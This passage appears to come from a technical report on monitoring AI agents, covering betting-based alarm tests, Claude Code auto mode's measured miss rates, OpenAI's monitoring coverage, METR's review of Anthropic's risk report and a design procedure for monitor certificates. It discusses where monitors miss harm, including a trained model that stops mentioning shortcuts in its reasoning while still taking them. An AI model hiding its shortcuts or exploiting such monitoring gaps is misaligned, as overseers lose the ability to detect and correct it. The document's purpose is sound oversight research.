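Most of these experiments stop when the monitor raises an alarm, but Cao and colleagues also tested an automatic response to it. Their monitor checks a learned barrier certificate, whose value should not rise on average. They tested it on a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. An alarm triggered a predefined intervention, which reduced the number of unsafe runs. The monitor's calculations took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average, so they would hardly slow the robot down.

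The monitor tests whether the certificate still fits the robot's behaviour and doesn't predict accidents. If an arm drifts towards the edge of its workspace in a way the certificate allows for, the monitor may not raise an alarm. An alarm means the certificate no longer fits, even if the arm is in no immediate danger.

Cao and colleagues' bettor sets its stake from a running total of changes in the certificate's value. If every change counted equally, this total would be the current value minus the starting value, and an early fall could cancel out a later rise. They therefore multiply the old total by 0.92 at each step, so a change loses half its influence after about eight steps.

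This monitor restarts with $1 in every run. A small fault that affects all runs might multiply the bettor's wealth by only 1.5 in each, so it would never reach $20 within a single run. A bettor who carried wealth over between runs would pass $20 in the eighth run. The 5% false-alarm limit would then cover all the runs together, but the alarm would no longer show which run was unsafe, and seven runs would already have finished without an intervention.

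## Monitors on real data streams and in deployed products

A monitor may fail on recorded data even if its theorem is correct and its code has no bugs, because researchers can ensure that its assumptions hold only when they generate the test data themselves. Han and Qu reported such a failure in August 2026, and Han and colleagues investigated its causes in a second University of Washington study that October. Most of the evidence on monitors in live products comes from the AI companies themselves, which publish error rates but no guarantees.

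### An alarm in every replay

Both studies used three large forecasting models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, to predict the next 96 values of a stream of measurements. The models themselves never changed. A small learner, a statistical method called a Kalman filter, corrected their forecasts and updated its corrections as new values arrived. Bad data can mislead such a learner, so a monitor watched its errors and changed its settings after an alarm. The monitor worked as follows:

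1. After each step, calculate a score, the squared forecast error relative to the error the learner expects.
2. Find $p_t$, roughly the share of the last 250 scores that were higher than the new one.
3. Multiply the wealth of each of 19 bettors by $\varepsilon\,p_t^{\varepsilon-1}$, where each bettor has a different $\varepsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.95.
4. Raise an alarm when the bettors' average wealth reaches $20, then put it back to $1.

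If $p_t$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 regardless of what came before, every factor averages 1 and the bets are fair. The monitor raised almost no alarms on exchangeable artificial scores, but it raised at least one in all 135 replays of recorded data. The median first alarm came after 460 steps, and the number of alarms per replay ranged from 18 to 1,340.

The 135 replays provide much less evidence than 135 separate streams would, because they all come from the same five recordings, each replayed with three forecasting models, three versions of the monitored system and three sets of random numbers. Nobody had added faults to these recordings, but traffic and weather vary with the hour and the season, so many alarms may have correctly signalled that the data were not exchangeable. Those alarms were still useless to an operator who wanted to know when the learner needed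 intervention.

The monitor's sliding window and resets depart from the theorem, but they don't explain the alarms. Han and colleagues replayed saved scores through the textbook version, which compares each score with all earlier ones and never resets. It reached $20 in all 180 replays, when the bound would allow 9. Han and Qu also tried e-detectors, which guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms instead of limiting the chance of any. At a threshold of 10,000, one e-detector produced a median of 320 alarms per replay, when it should have averaged between 1.3 and 5.2, depending on the length of the stream.

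### Labels that share 95 of their 96 values

One cause is the overlap between consecutive forecasts. If the values are hourly, a one-hour storm that the model didn't predict adds a large error to 96 forecasts in a row.

Han and colleagues prove that this breaks exchangeability even for a perfect forecaster whose errors are independent from hour to hour. Each score is then a sum of 96 squared errors, and the correlation between two scores $k$ steps apart is

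$$\frac{96-k}{96} \quad\text{for } k < 96,$$

and zero from there on. Neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.99.

A betting test treats each score as new evidence, so when labels overlap it counts the same storm many times. Five scores in a row in the top 5% would raise the monitor's wealth from $1 to at least $36. If scores were independent, the chance of that in any given five steps would be about 1 in 3 million, but overlapping labels make it far more likely because a score in the top 5% usually has neighbours there too.

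In the simulation, changing only this overlap raised crossings from 2 or 3 of 60 to 58 or 59 of 60. The simulation used the textbook test and scored the forecasts with the correct model and noise level, so learning could not have caused the crossings. When Han and colleagues added the learner, the result was nearly the same, with 1 or 2 crossings for fresh labels and 54 or 55 for overlapping ones. This is the strongest result in either study, because the proof and the experiment agree and only the overlap differed between the two conditions.

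### Why spacing the labels helps

Forecasts made 96 steps apart share no label values, so a monitor that uses only every 96th score avoids the overlap. If the underlying errors are independent and the scorer is correct, the remaining scores are independent too. Han and colleagues prove that Ville's inequality then applies again.

However, spacing leaves only about 208 scores from a stream of 20,000 steps, and the monitor can't react between them. A shorter sequence also has fewer chances to set off a false alarm, so some of the improvement could be due to length alone. Han and colleagues checked this by comparing spaced scores with matched blocks of consecutive ones. In the simulation with overlapping labels and a correct scorer, 0.9% of the spaced sequences crossed the alarm level, compared with 73.5% of the matched blocks, so length explains very little of the improvement.

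The proof doesn't cover a scorer that learns. Its settings at each step depend on earlier labels, so its scores can remain dependent even when their labels don't overlap. Real errors may also depend on each other over more than 96 steps. Electricity use, for example, has a weekly cycle, which raised the correlation between scores about 168 steps apart.

On the recorded streams, spacing out the scores reduced the share of saved score sequences that crossed the alarm threshold from about two thirds to between 3% and 4%. Han and colleagues present this only as a description, not as a 5% guarantee, because many of the sequences come from the same replay. When they ran the system with a monitor that received only every 96th score, it raised alarms in 10 or 11 of 45 replays instead of all 45, while a valid 5% test would have raised alarms in about 2.

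### A learner that has not settled

By changing one part at a time, Han and colleagues also found out why the complete system had raised alarms in all 60 simulations with drift-free artificial data. The learner's first estimate of the stream's noise was too high, so its early errors looked small by comparison. As the estimate fell towards the true value, the average score rose from 90.2 to 96.1. Each new score therefore tended to exceed most of the earlier ones, and the bettors profited from what looked like drift.

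Each of the eleven versions that learned the noise level after the standard warm-up raised false alarms in all 60 simulations. The eight that held it fixed each did so in only 1 to 3 of 60, even though the fixed value was about three times too high. The monitor uses only the rank of each score, so a constant error does no harm. Lengthening the warm-up from 500 to 2,000 steps also eliminated the false alarms.

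The Ljung–Box test, a standard test for dependence, was a poor guide to this problem. When the learner started with the correct noise level, the test detected dependence in 58 of 60 simulations, but the monitor raised an alarm in only 2. A company relying on the test would have rejected a monitor that worked in this setting.

With the noise level held fixed, the monitor still raised an alarm in all 45 replays of the recorded streams. The errors of the original forecasting models, with no learner at all, also crossed the alarm level in all 45, so settling doesn't explain the alarms. Han and colleagues also scored each forecast distance separately (only the one-step-ahead forecasts, for example), so that no measured value counted twice. Between 21 and 90 of 90 replays still crossed the alarm level, depending on the distance, so overlap isn't the whole explanation either. The streams evidently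 have enough dependence of their own to make the test fail.

A detector can also miss a change because the learner adapts to it. When Han and colleagues added a lasting change to the streams, the learner adapted within 96 steps, and a detector reading its errors raised no alarm over the next 960 steps in any of 45 replays. The same detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 replays when it read the errors of the unchanged forecasting model, and in none of the matching replays without the change. However, a response to such an alarm that protects the learner from corrupted data also slows its adaptation to a genuine change.

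### How the response did the damage

False alarms were more than a nuisance because every alarm started 50 steps of recovery, during which the learner gave more weight to new data. Recovery included partially resetting the Kalman filter's covariance, which records how uncertain the filter's corrections are. A Kalman filter reacts more strongly to the latest error when it is more uncertain.

On the weather stream, errors rose for a while before step 18,536, and the monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps, so the learner never left recovery. At that step, the learner's error with TimesFM 2.5 reached 12 times that of the same learner with no monitor. Over the whole stream, the average squared error rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two forecasting models, the error grew so large that the experiment's safeguard ended all six replays.

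Han and Qu identified the reset as the harmful part. A version that responded only with the reset failed at the same step in all six replays, while one that only increased the learner's assumed rate of change failed in none of nine. In the October study, removing the reset reduced such failures from 60 to 1 across 450 replays, most of which included deliberately corrupted labels.

These failures depended on giving the learner all 96 future values immediately after each forecast, which no live system could do. When Han and colleagues delayed the labels by 96 steps, the full monitor had only 2 failures in 450 replays. It still had the largest error on the weather stream of the four main versions tested, so realistic feedback reduced the harm but did not remove it. With the delay, the learner itself also did worse than the uncorrected forecasts in 29 of 30 comparisons.

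The only part of the system that helped was a separate check that limited the learner's reaction to isolated extreme errors, and it had no guarantee. On one stream of electricity-transformer data, corrupting 5% of the labels raised the error by 332% without this check and by 15% with it. The system switched the check off during recovery, so frequent alarms kept disabling it. A plain cutoff with no betting test did even better against isolated errors, but on clean data it intervened on a median of 34% of steps, although it was designed to intervene on 0.1%. None of the versions reliably protected against long stretches of corrupted labels.

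Han and Qu conclude that monitors still need a response that does limited harm when the alarm is wrong. In these replays, a drastic response ran dozens or hundreds of times, though it may seem acceptable if a false alarm is supposed to occur in at most 5% of deployments.

### From forecasts to language-model agents

Both studies tested one kind of learner on the same five streams, and neither included a language-model agent, so the figure of 135 out of 135 is not a valid estimate for agents. However, the causes can arise in any system with the same structure.

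Overlap occurs whenever successive scores reuse data. If a monitor rereads the whole transcript after every step, its score at step 100 reuses the 99 steps behind its previous score. Feeding those scores into a test of exchangeability would repeat the forecasting error. The single-run monitors described earlier avoid this when their thresholds are set from past runs, because they treat each complete run as one case and allow any dependence between its steps. A deployment monitor that takes one score per run also has no overlap, although neighbouring runs can still be alike if they share an agent's notes or belong to the same long project.

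An agent that learns an office's habits during its first weeks would go through a period much like settling. Its scores would drift even if the work stayed the same, and a monitor could flag improvement as a fault. If an alarm also adds a warning to the agent's instructions, the monitor itself makes later runs differ from the calibration runs. The size of these effects in practice is unknown, since nobody seems to have published an equivalent replay for language-model agents.

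### Error rates for Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In auto mode, another model decides whether to allow an action, instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), low-risk actions such as reading files skip this check. A fast filter checks the rest, and a slower model that reasons before answering reviews whatever the filter flags.

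When auto mode's monitor blocks an action, the agent is told why and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program asks a person, or stops if nobody is available. A false alarm usually leads to only one retry. At the published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 100 harmless actions subject to the check has about a 33% chance of at least one block, if errors are independent, so stopping the session at every block would make the product hard to use.

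The first three rates in the table come from the March post. The other two come from a controlled study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The intervals are exact binomial, valid when the cases are independent and the data are analyzed only once, at a planned point.

| What was measured | Errors | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions by staff's agents, wrongly blocked | about 40 of 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.29% to 0.54% |
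| Real dangerous actions, allowed | 9 of 52 | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| Artificial data thefts, allowed | 57 of 1,000 | 5.7% | 4.3% to 7.3% |
| Dangerous commands in the study, allowed by auto mode | 116 of 1,053 | 11% | 9% to 13% |
| The same commands, approved by people | 910 of 1,053 | 86% | 84% to 88% |

The false-alarm rate is well established for Anthropic's own staff during the period sampled. The miss rate on real dangerous actions is much less certain because the sample included only 52 of them. If an agent attempts ten such actions and misses are independent, the chance that auto mode blocks all ten is 15% at the measured miss rate, but could be anywhere from 3% to 43% within the interval for that rate. Estimating the miss rate to within three percentage points would take about 600 dangerous actions.

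Even that wide interval does not account for two sources of error. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used the same 52 to tune the fast filter and compare designs, which tends to make a monitor look better on those cases than on new ones. The 6.6% miss rate Anthropic gives for the filter alone does not match any whole number of misses out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%), so there is no count from which to compute an interval.

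Staged thefts are easier to collect than real cases, but the monitor missed them only a third as often. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Staged thefts test this judgement less, so their 5.7% miss rate isn't a reliable predictor of such misses.

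### People as a comparison

In the August study, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, and one of the permission requests they saw was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. They knew they were in a study but didn't know what it measured. They blocked 14% of the dangerous commands overall, but only about 5% when they had already seen 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer.

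A tired human reviewer might add little to the protection auto mode provides. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but would have blocked about 16 if human and machine misses were independent. The two checks tended to miss the same commands, so multiplying their miss rates would overstate the protection from using both. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and people with something to lose might read more carefully. If many testers saw the same command, the interval for auto mode should also be wider than the table suggests.

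Anthropic's data from real use show a difference in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so differences in the work or in the grading could account for part of the gap. Neither figure includes sessions that the safety system failed to flag.

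Another field report says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the monitor is useful. A 0.4% false-alarm rate would produce the same figure if the monitor checked 26 harmless actions in a typical session. Without labels for the blocked actions, readers can't tell useful blocks from false alarms.

The August post also describes an independent test with 72 scenarios, each tried ten times, in which outside content carried malicious instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4% if all attempts were independent, but about 4% if the ten repetitions of a scenario always had the same result. In either case, the test provides little evidence about the monitor, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the models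 ran without it.

An outside test of ambiguous requests found much higher error rates. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the researchers varied how clearly a request authorised an action, how many objects the action affected and how risky it was. Of the 253 actions tested, 142 went beyond the user's authority, and auto mode allowed 115 of these, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, or 20%. The exact interval for the miss rate is 74% to 87%, but the true uncertainty is larger because the actions came from only 128 related scenarios.

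This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the test concentrated on difficult cases and also counted actions that never reach the checking model. Among actions that did reach it, the miss rate was 70% (64 misses). The other 51 misses were actions that the product's rules allow without a check. A published rate for the checking model can therefore be much lower than the miss rate of the whole product.

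### Coverage

A monitor can't catch harm in runs it doesn't cover. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said earlier that less than 0.1% of the traffic from its internal coding agents was unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on October 29, 2026, OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement-learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

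A monitor that covers 99.9% of runs may cover a smaller share of the harmful ones. If the office agent completes a million runs in a quarter, the unmonitored 0.1% is 1,000 runs, which could in principle include all 100 harmful ones. If they include ten, a monitor that misses 10% of the harmful runs it checks would miss 9 of the other 90, so 19 of the 100 would go undetected. Custom setups may well carry more risk than average, because they often lack the standard restrictions as well as the monitor.

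In OpenAI's system, small classifiers process the model's activations, a language model reviews behaviour, and further automated stages investigate before people respond. This layered design saves money and removes false alarms, but if each layer examines only what the previous one flagged, later layers can't recover earlier misses. If each of four layers passed on 95% of the harmful cases it received, 81% would reach a person. Auto mode also has this property. Its second check reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but misses on real dangerous actions rose from 6.6% to 17%.

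OpenAI says it evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. Only the audits can estimate how much harm the monitor misses in ordinary use, and full coverage alone does not establish an error rate.

### METR's judgement of Anthropic's evidence

Companies also use monitoring to support broader safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers didn't intend. The supporting evidence includes evaluations of how Anthropic monitors internal use, as well as evidence about what the models can do and how they behave in tests.

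METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess agreed with Anthropic's that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

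How much a lack of alerts should reduce concern depends heavily on the monitor's miss rate. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent behaves dangerously, and a monitor that never raises false alarms then reports nothing for a year. If the monitor had a 90% chance of catching such behaviour, the probability of dangerous behaviour falls to about 1%. If it had only a 30% chance, the probability falls to about 7%. A company that doesn't know the monitor's detection rate can't reliably estimate the risk from the lack of alerts.

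For METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their work as relatively lightweight, so they didn't measure the monitor's error rates. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

### When training changes what a signal means

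A monitor's error rates can become outdated when the model it watches is trained further, even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose a developer wants a model to take fewer shortcuts, and penalises it whenever it mentions one in its written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Before this training, the model takes 100 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks and mentions 90 of them. Afterwards, it takes 60 and mentions 30.

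A model can lower a penalty on its text by no longer taking shortcuts or by taking them without writing about them. Training reinforces either change, and a monitor that reads only the text can't tell them apart. In this example, a monitor that raises an alarm at every mention of a shortcut misses 10% of shortcuts before the training and 50% afterwards, while its alarm count falls from 90 to 30. Staff who judged safety by that count would think it had improved much more than it had.

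This breaks the link between calibration runs and later runs more directly than ordinary drift does. Such training changes the relation between reasoning and behaviour that a threshold set beforehand relies on. More calibration data from the old model would only give a more precise estimate of a miss rate that no longer applies.

Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep the signal stable between models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. A miss rate measured on an earlier model could therefore greatly understate Astra's.

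Auto mode's action check is less exposed to this problem because Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the record before the checking model reads it, leaving the user's requests and the actions the agent tried to take. The check's error rates can still change when a new model attempts different kinds of actions, and the 17% figure is based on 52 real cases from agents in use before the March post.

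## Designing a monitor whose reliability can be checked

An outsider can check a monitor's reliability only if its designers have written down what counts as a false alarm, how many runs the claim covers and when the claim stops applying. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* proposes that designers fix eight such points before testing, including the unit judged, the calibration data and the cost of an alarm, and treats a change to any of them as a new claim. The eight decisions below are similar. Their order matters because some depend on earlier ones. For example, designers cannot collect calibration data until they have decided whether the monitor judges steps or whole runs.

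The example is a larger version of the office service. Its agents complete 10,000 runs a week, of which about 100 are harmful. The company wants to stop dangerous emails before they are sent, and its staff can review about 700 runs a week.

### 1. The unit

The company judges whole runs because an alarm at any step interrupts the run and takes up a reviewer's time. A limit on each step would be much weaker. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a run of twelve independent steps with no problems has an 11% chance of at least one.

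*ConfGuard* (2026) reports this problem in a monitor for language-model agents that do predictive maintenance. Calibrating on separate time windows gave an average false-alarm rate of 9.8% on machines that ran until they failed, above the 5% limit. Calibrating on each machine's whole history brought every monitor under the limit, as long as the calibration machines and the later ones came from the same kind of fleet.

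The unit also determines how many independent examples the company has. Forty payroll runs from one client's template may provide little more evidence than one run. The same template shouldn't appear in both training and test data, but this mistake is easy to make. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* used a refusal benchmark in which 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set.

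### 2. The horizon and what ends it

A run ends when the agent finishes or reaches 40 steps. The company needs this cap because longer runs would have more chances to set off an alarm than the past runs used to choose the threshold. The certificate covers 13 weeks or 130,000 runs, whichever comes first, so that nobody relies on old calibration data indefinitely.

The monitor must also be able to raise an alarm within the horizon. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a monitor that needed 40 turns of conversation before it could raise an alarm, although the first planned change came at turn 34. On artificial data with a change at turn 31, this monitor had detected nothing by turn 33, while one with a fixed baseline had detected 45% of small changes and nearly all larger ones.

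### 3. The error to certify

The company certifies the false-alarm rate because it has thousands of harmless runs for calibration. It has few harmful runs, and a monitor caught most of the ones it knows about, so a miss rate calculated from them would be too low.

Testing a monitor on staged harmful runs measures how often it misses them, but the result is not a guarantee. If the monitor misses 20 of 100 staged runs, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 28%, and that limit applies only to harm that resembles the staged runs.

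### 4. The score and its timing

In the Lisbon run, the agent emailed the salary file at step 7 and the alarm came at step 8. A score calculated after an action can only limit further damage, so the company scores every outgoing email before the agent sends it.

The company compares candidate scores by how many harmful runs each catches at a 1% false-alarm rate, and gives each the same information at the same point in the run. Equal information matters when one candidate reads the model's activations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that activations are a fixed function of the text the model has processed, so they can't contain information about the outcome that the full text lacks. A probe may still extract that information better or with less computation than a text classifier, but the company has to measure whether it does.

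### 5. The guarantee

The choice of method depends mainly on how long runs last and what the company knows about its data.

| Situation | Method | What it assumes | What it doesn't promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs of known length | A threshold from the most suspicious point of each past fine run | New fine runs come from the same distribution as the past ones | Few misses, or the same false-alarm rate in every group of users |
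| Runs without a fixed end | A likelihood ratio, with an alarm at $1/\alpha$ | The ratio is exact, or at least gives a fair bet on fine runs | The stated limit if the ratio is a poor estimate |
| Drifting data with some labels | Zhang and colleagues' risk monitoring, with many machine labels and a few true ones | Staff label randomly chosen runs at every step, and label them correctly | Fast detection of a late change, or a verdict on any single run |
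| Data of unknown origin | A threshold that adjusts itself after every run | Scores lie between 0 and 1 | That the alarms are right, or that more harm brings more alarms |

For agents, Sadhuka and colleagues generally recommend the threshold from past runs. They suggest that $1/\alpha$ may be preferable when an agent can take arbitrarily many steps or might never stop.

The self-adjusting threshold keeps the alarm rate close to its target even if an adversary chooses the scores. Suppose the company wants alarms on 1% of runs. It lowers the threshold by 0.0495 after each run with an alarm and raises it by 0.0005 after each run without one. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold always stays within a range 1.05 wide, so its rises and falls must nearly cancel. Any 10,000 consecutive runs therefore produce between 79 and 121 alarms.

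This is a bounded-horizon guarantee with almost no assumptions, but it only fixes the number of alarms. If the agent slowly gets worse and all its scores fall by 0.1, the threshold falls too, and the monitor raises only about two extra alarms in total. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that a second detector can still find such drift in the alarm rate, because the rate varies unusually little when nothing is wrong. A detector that treats the alarms as independent coin flips allows for too much variation. If the drift is ten times slower, that detector needs about 100 times as much data, whereas one that accounts for the smaller variation needs about ten times as much.

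The office service has short runs with a cap, so the company takes its threshold from past runs. It must then choose between two versions of the 1% limit:

- Control on average needs at least 99 fine calibration runs. If the threshold equals the lowest score among them, a new fine run has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring lower still.
- Control with 95% confidence needs at least 299. The false-alarm rate can exceed 1% only if no calibration run falls among the most suspicious 1% of fine runs, and $0.99^{299}$ is just under 5%.

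With 99 calibration runs, up to 37% of possible calibration sets still give a false-alarm rate above 1%. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the stricter version when a single violation would have serious consequences and the company has enough data. The stricter version also requires independent calibration runs, because exchangeability alone isn't enough for the 95% statement.

At either minimum, one odd but harmless run with a very low score can make the monitor almost useless, because the threshold can't be higher than that score. More data make the rule less sensitive to such runs. At 95% confidence, the rule allows one calibration run to set off an alarm if there are at least 473 calibration runs, two if there are 628 and four if there are 913. The company labels 1,000 randomly chosen runs, finds that 990 are fine, and so sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score among those 990.

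These 990 runs must be separate from those used to train the score. The bounds in *Learn then Bet* allow the same runs to serve both purposes only if swapping a few training runs barely changes the learned rule.

### 6. The audit plan

The monitor leaves about 9,800 runs a week unflagged. If 20 of these are harmful, the harmful share is about 0.2%, which the company adopts as its limit. If the monitor's miss rate doubles, the share rises to 0.4%.

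Staff audit 5% of unflagged runs at random and use a betting test on the results. The bettor's wealth doubles with every harmful run they find and falls by 0.2% with every fine one, and the test raises an alarm at $20. If the miss rate has doubled, the expected growth of log wealth per audit is

$$0.004\,\ln\frac{0.004}{0.002} + 0.996\,\ln\frac{0.996}{0.998} \approx 0.00077 .$$

Dividing $\ln 20$ by this figure gives about 3,900 audits, so the time to an alarm depends on the audit rate:

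| Share of unflagged runs audited | Audits per week | Average time to notice | Harmful runs missed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 39 weeks | about 1,550 |
| 5% | 490 | 8 weeks | about 310 |
| 20% | 1,960 | 2 weeks | about 77 |

At a 1% rate, the certificate would end long before the company noticed a doubling. Even at 5%, the alarm takes eight weeks only if the doubling happens at the start of the certificate. If it happens after five weeks at the 0.2% limit, the bettor has already lost money, so the alarm takes about four weeks longer.

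*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* also finds that the audit rate mainly affects how quickly its test detects a break, since the test remains valid at any rate above zero. In simulations with a 40% audit rate, the test detected the break in 96% of cases, at a median of 3.5 epochs (the simulation's unit of time) after it began.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checks on whether people still understand research done by AI, advises choosing some audits at random so that trends remain meaningful. The same advice applies here, where staff may want to audit only runs that look suspicious. The paper calculates that if a quarter of cases fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At the office service's failure rate of 0.2%, the same chance requires about 2,300 audits.

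Doubling the monitor's miss rate would have the same effect on the audits as doubling the number of harmful runs, so an audit alarm doesn't prove that the monitor has got worse. Staff can tell the two apart by how many of the monitor's alarms they confirm each week, which falls from 80 to 60 if the miss rate has doubled and rises to 160 if harmful runs have doubled.

The audits also need careful labels. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, so a quick click on "approve" is poor evidence that an action was safe. If auditors recognise only half of the harmful runs they read, the share they find will still be 0.2% after the miss rate doubles, and the test will probably never raise an alarm.

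### 7. The response to an alarm

The monitor interrupts at most 99 of the 9,900 fine runs each week if the assumptions behind its false-alarm limit hold, but it could interrupt all of them if those assumptions fail. Before letting alarms trigger automatic action, the company therefore needs a limit on the damage from false alarms that doesn't depend on the statistical guarantee.

Even an accurate monitor can do harm when it intervenes. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether an agent would fail. When it predicted failure, the program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA questions, this cut one agent's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while another agent's hardly changed. The effect depended more on how each agent coped with interruptions than on how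 accurate the predictions were.

Let $p$ be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those that the intervention saves, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it ruins. Vasudev and colleagues write the change in the success rate as

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d ,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a household simulation, they estimated $r$ at 12% and $d$ at 56%, so intervention could help only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail. The agent failed on 89%, and intervention did help slightly.

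At the office service, $p$ is 1%. Suppose the response saves 80% of harmful runs and a ruined run counts as much as a harmful one. To do more good than harm, the response must then ruin fewer than 0.8% of fine runs. With a 1% false-alarm rate, about 80% of false alarms can ruin the run before reaching that limit, but with a 20% rate only 4% can. A company that considers a leak much worse than an unfinished task can accept more ruined runs.

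Vasudev and colleagues recommend a 50-task pilot to estimate these rates. When harm is this rare, 50 runs will usually contain no harmful ones, so the pilot can measure only $d$, the share of wrong alarms that ruin a run. To measure it, the company can deliberately trigger alarms in 50 harmless runs. If none of the runs fails as a result, the 95% upper limit on $d$ is 5.8%.

The company chooses a mild response. An alarm holds the email until a person releases or rejects it, and the agent continues with the rest of its task. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a similarly mild response.

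The company expects about 180 alarms a week, including correct ones. If a week's count reaches 300, the agent switches to a drafts-only mode and employees send every email themselves, which is the worst outcome wrong alarms can cause. Switching the monitor off at 300 would also limit the harm from wrong alarms, but an attacker could then disable the monitor by setting off alarms deliberately.

Han and colleagues also limited the response in their forecasting system. They removed the harmful reset and stopped new alarms from restarting a recovery. After these changes, no replay on clean data failed.

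### 8. Changes that void the certificate

The threshold comes from one combination of model, prompt, tools and users. Changing any of these, or changing the monitor itself, such as by using a new scoring model, can alter the scores of acceptable runs.

Some model updates are more likely than others to degrade a monitor. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and combining it with quantization did so in 54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes that predicted refusals were the least.

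Duan recommends revalidating such monitors by default after fine-tuning. A repair that realigns the new activations with the old ones, without labels, worked in all 111 cases that needed it. The company would still have to recalibrate the threshold, since a restored AUROC doesn't establish a 1% false-alarm rate. Labelling the minimum of 299 acceptable runs takes about 25 hours at five minutes a run. The agent stays in drafts-only mode until that work is finished.

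### The control test

The last check before launch is to run the finished monitor on data known to be harmless and count the alarms. It can reveal faults in the program and failed assumptions that a proof can't. The company proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze the whole monitor, including its threshold, memory and any rules for restarting.
2. Collect 1,000 new fine runs from later weeks and, where possible, from other clients than the calibration runs. A random split of the old data would make the two sets exchangeable by design.
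3. Start the monitor in the state it will have at launch and let every run continue to its natural end or the 40-step cap.
4. Count the runs with at least one alarm. The monitor fails if there are 16 or more.
5. Repeat some of the runs with the response switched on, in a copy of the office where emails go nowhere.

A monitor with a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of failing at step 4, and one with a rate of 2% has about an 85% chance. The test is therefore good at finding large faults but doesn't replace the calibration guarantee.

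The audit test needs its own check for false alarms over the full 13 weeks. The company can simulate 2,000 certificates in which exactly 0.2% of unflagged runs are harmful, and at most about 100 of them should produce an alarm. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) tested how calibration affected its detector on 2,000 simulated streams that contained no change. With 30 calibration examples, false alarms came at about the same times as for an ideal detector that was given the true average, but with fewer examples, some came earlier.

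If a monitor that learns or compares runs over time fails, shuffling the data can help locate the fault. A monitor that passes only on shuffled data is reacting to the order of the runs. Han and colleagues' complete forecasting system raised alarms in all 60 simulations even after shuffling, but in only 1 of 60 when they stopped it from learning its settings, which suggested that the learner was at fault.

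The control data must be harmless at full length. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, the dialogues meant as harmless controls got worse on their own as their history grew. For one measure, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% false-alarm target. A monitor that never raises an alarm would also pass the control test, so the company tests the same frozen version on the 100 staged harmful runs.

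### The certificate

A certificate should give an outsider enough detail to repeat the tests. It needs exact versions, the unit and horizon, the error limit with its confidence level and assumptions, and the raw counts behind each rate. Han and Qu likewise ask for raw alarm counts on clean data and a control test at the deployed horizon. The certificate should also state which errors it doesn't limit. For the office service it might read:

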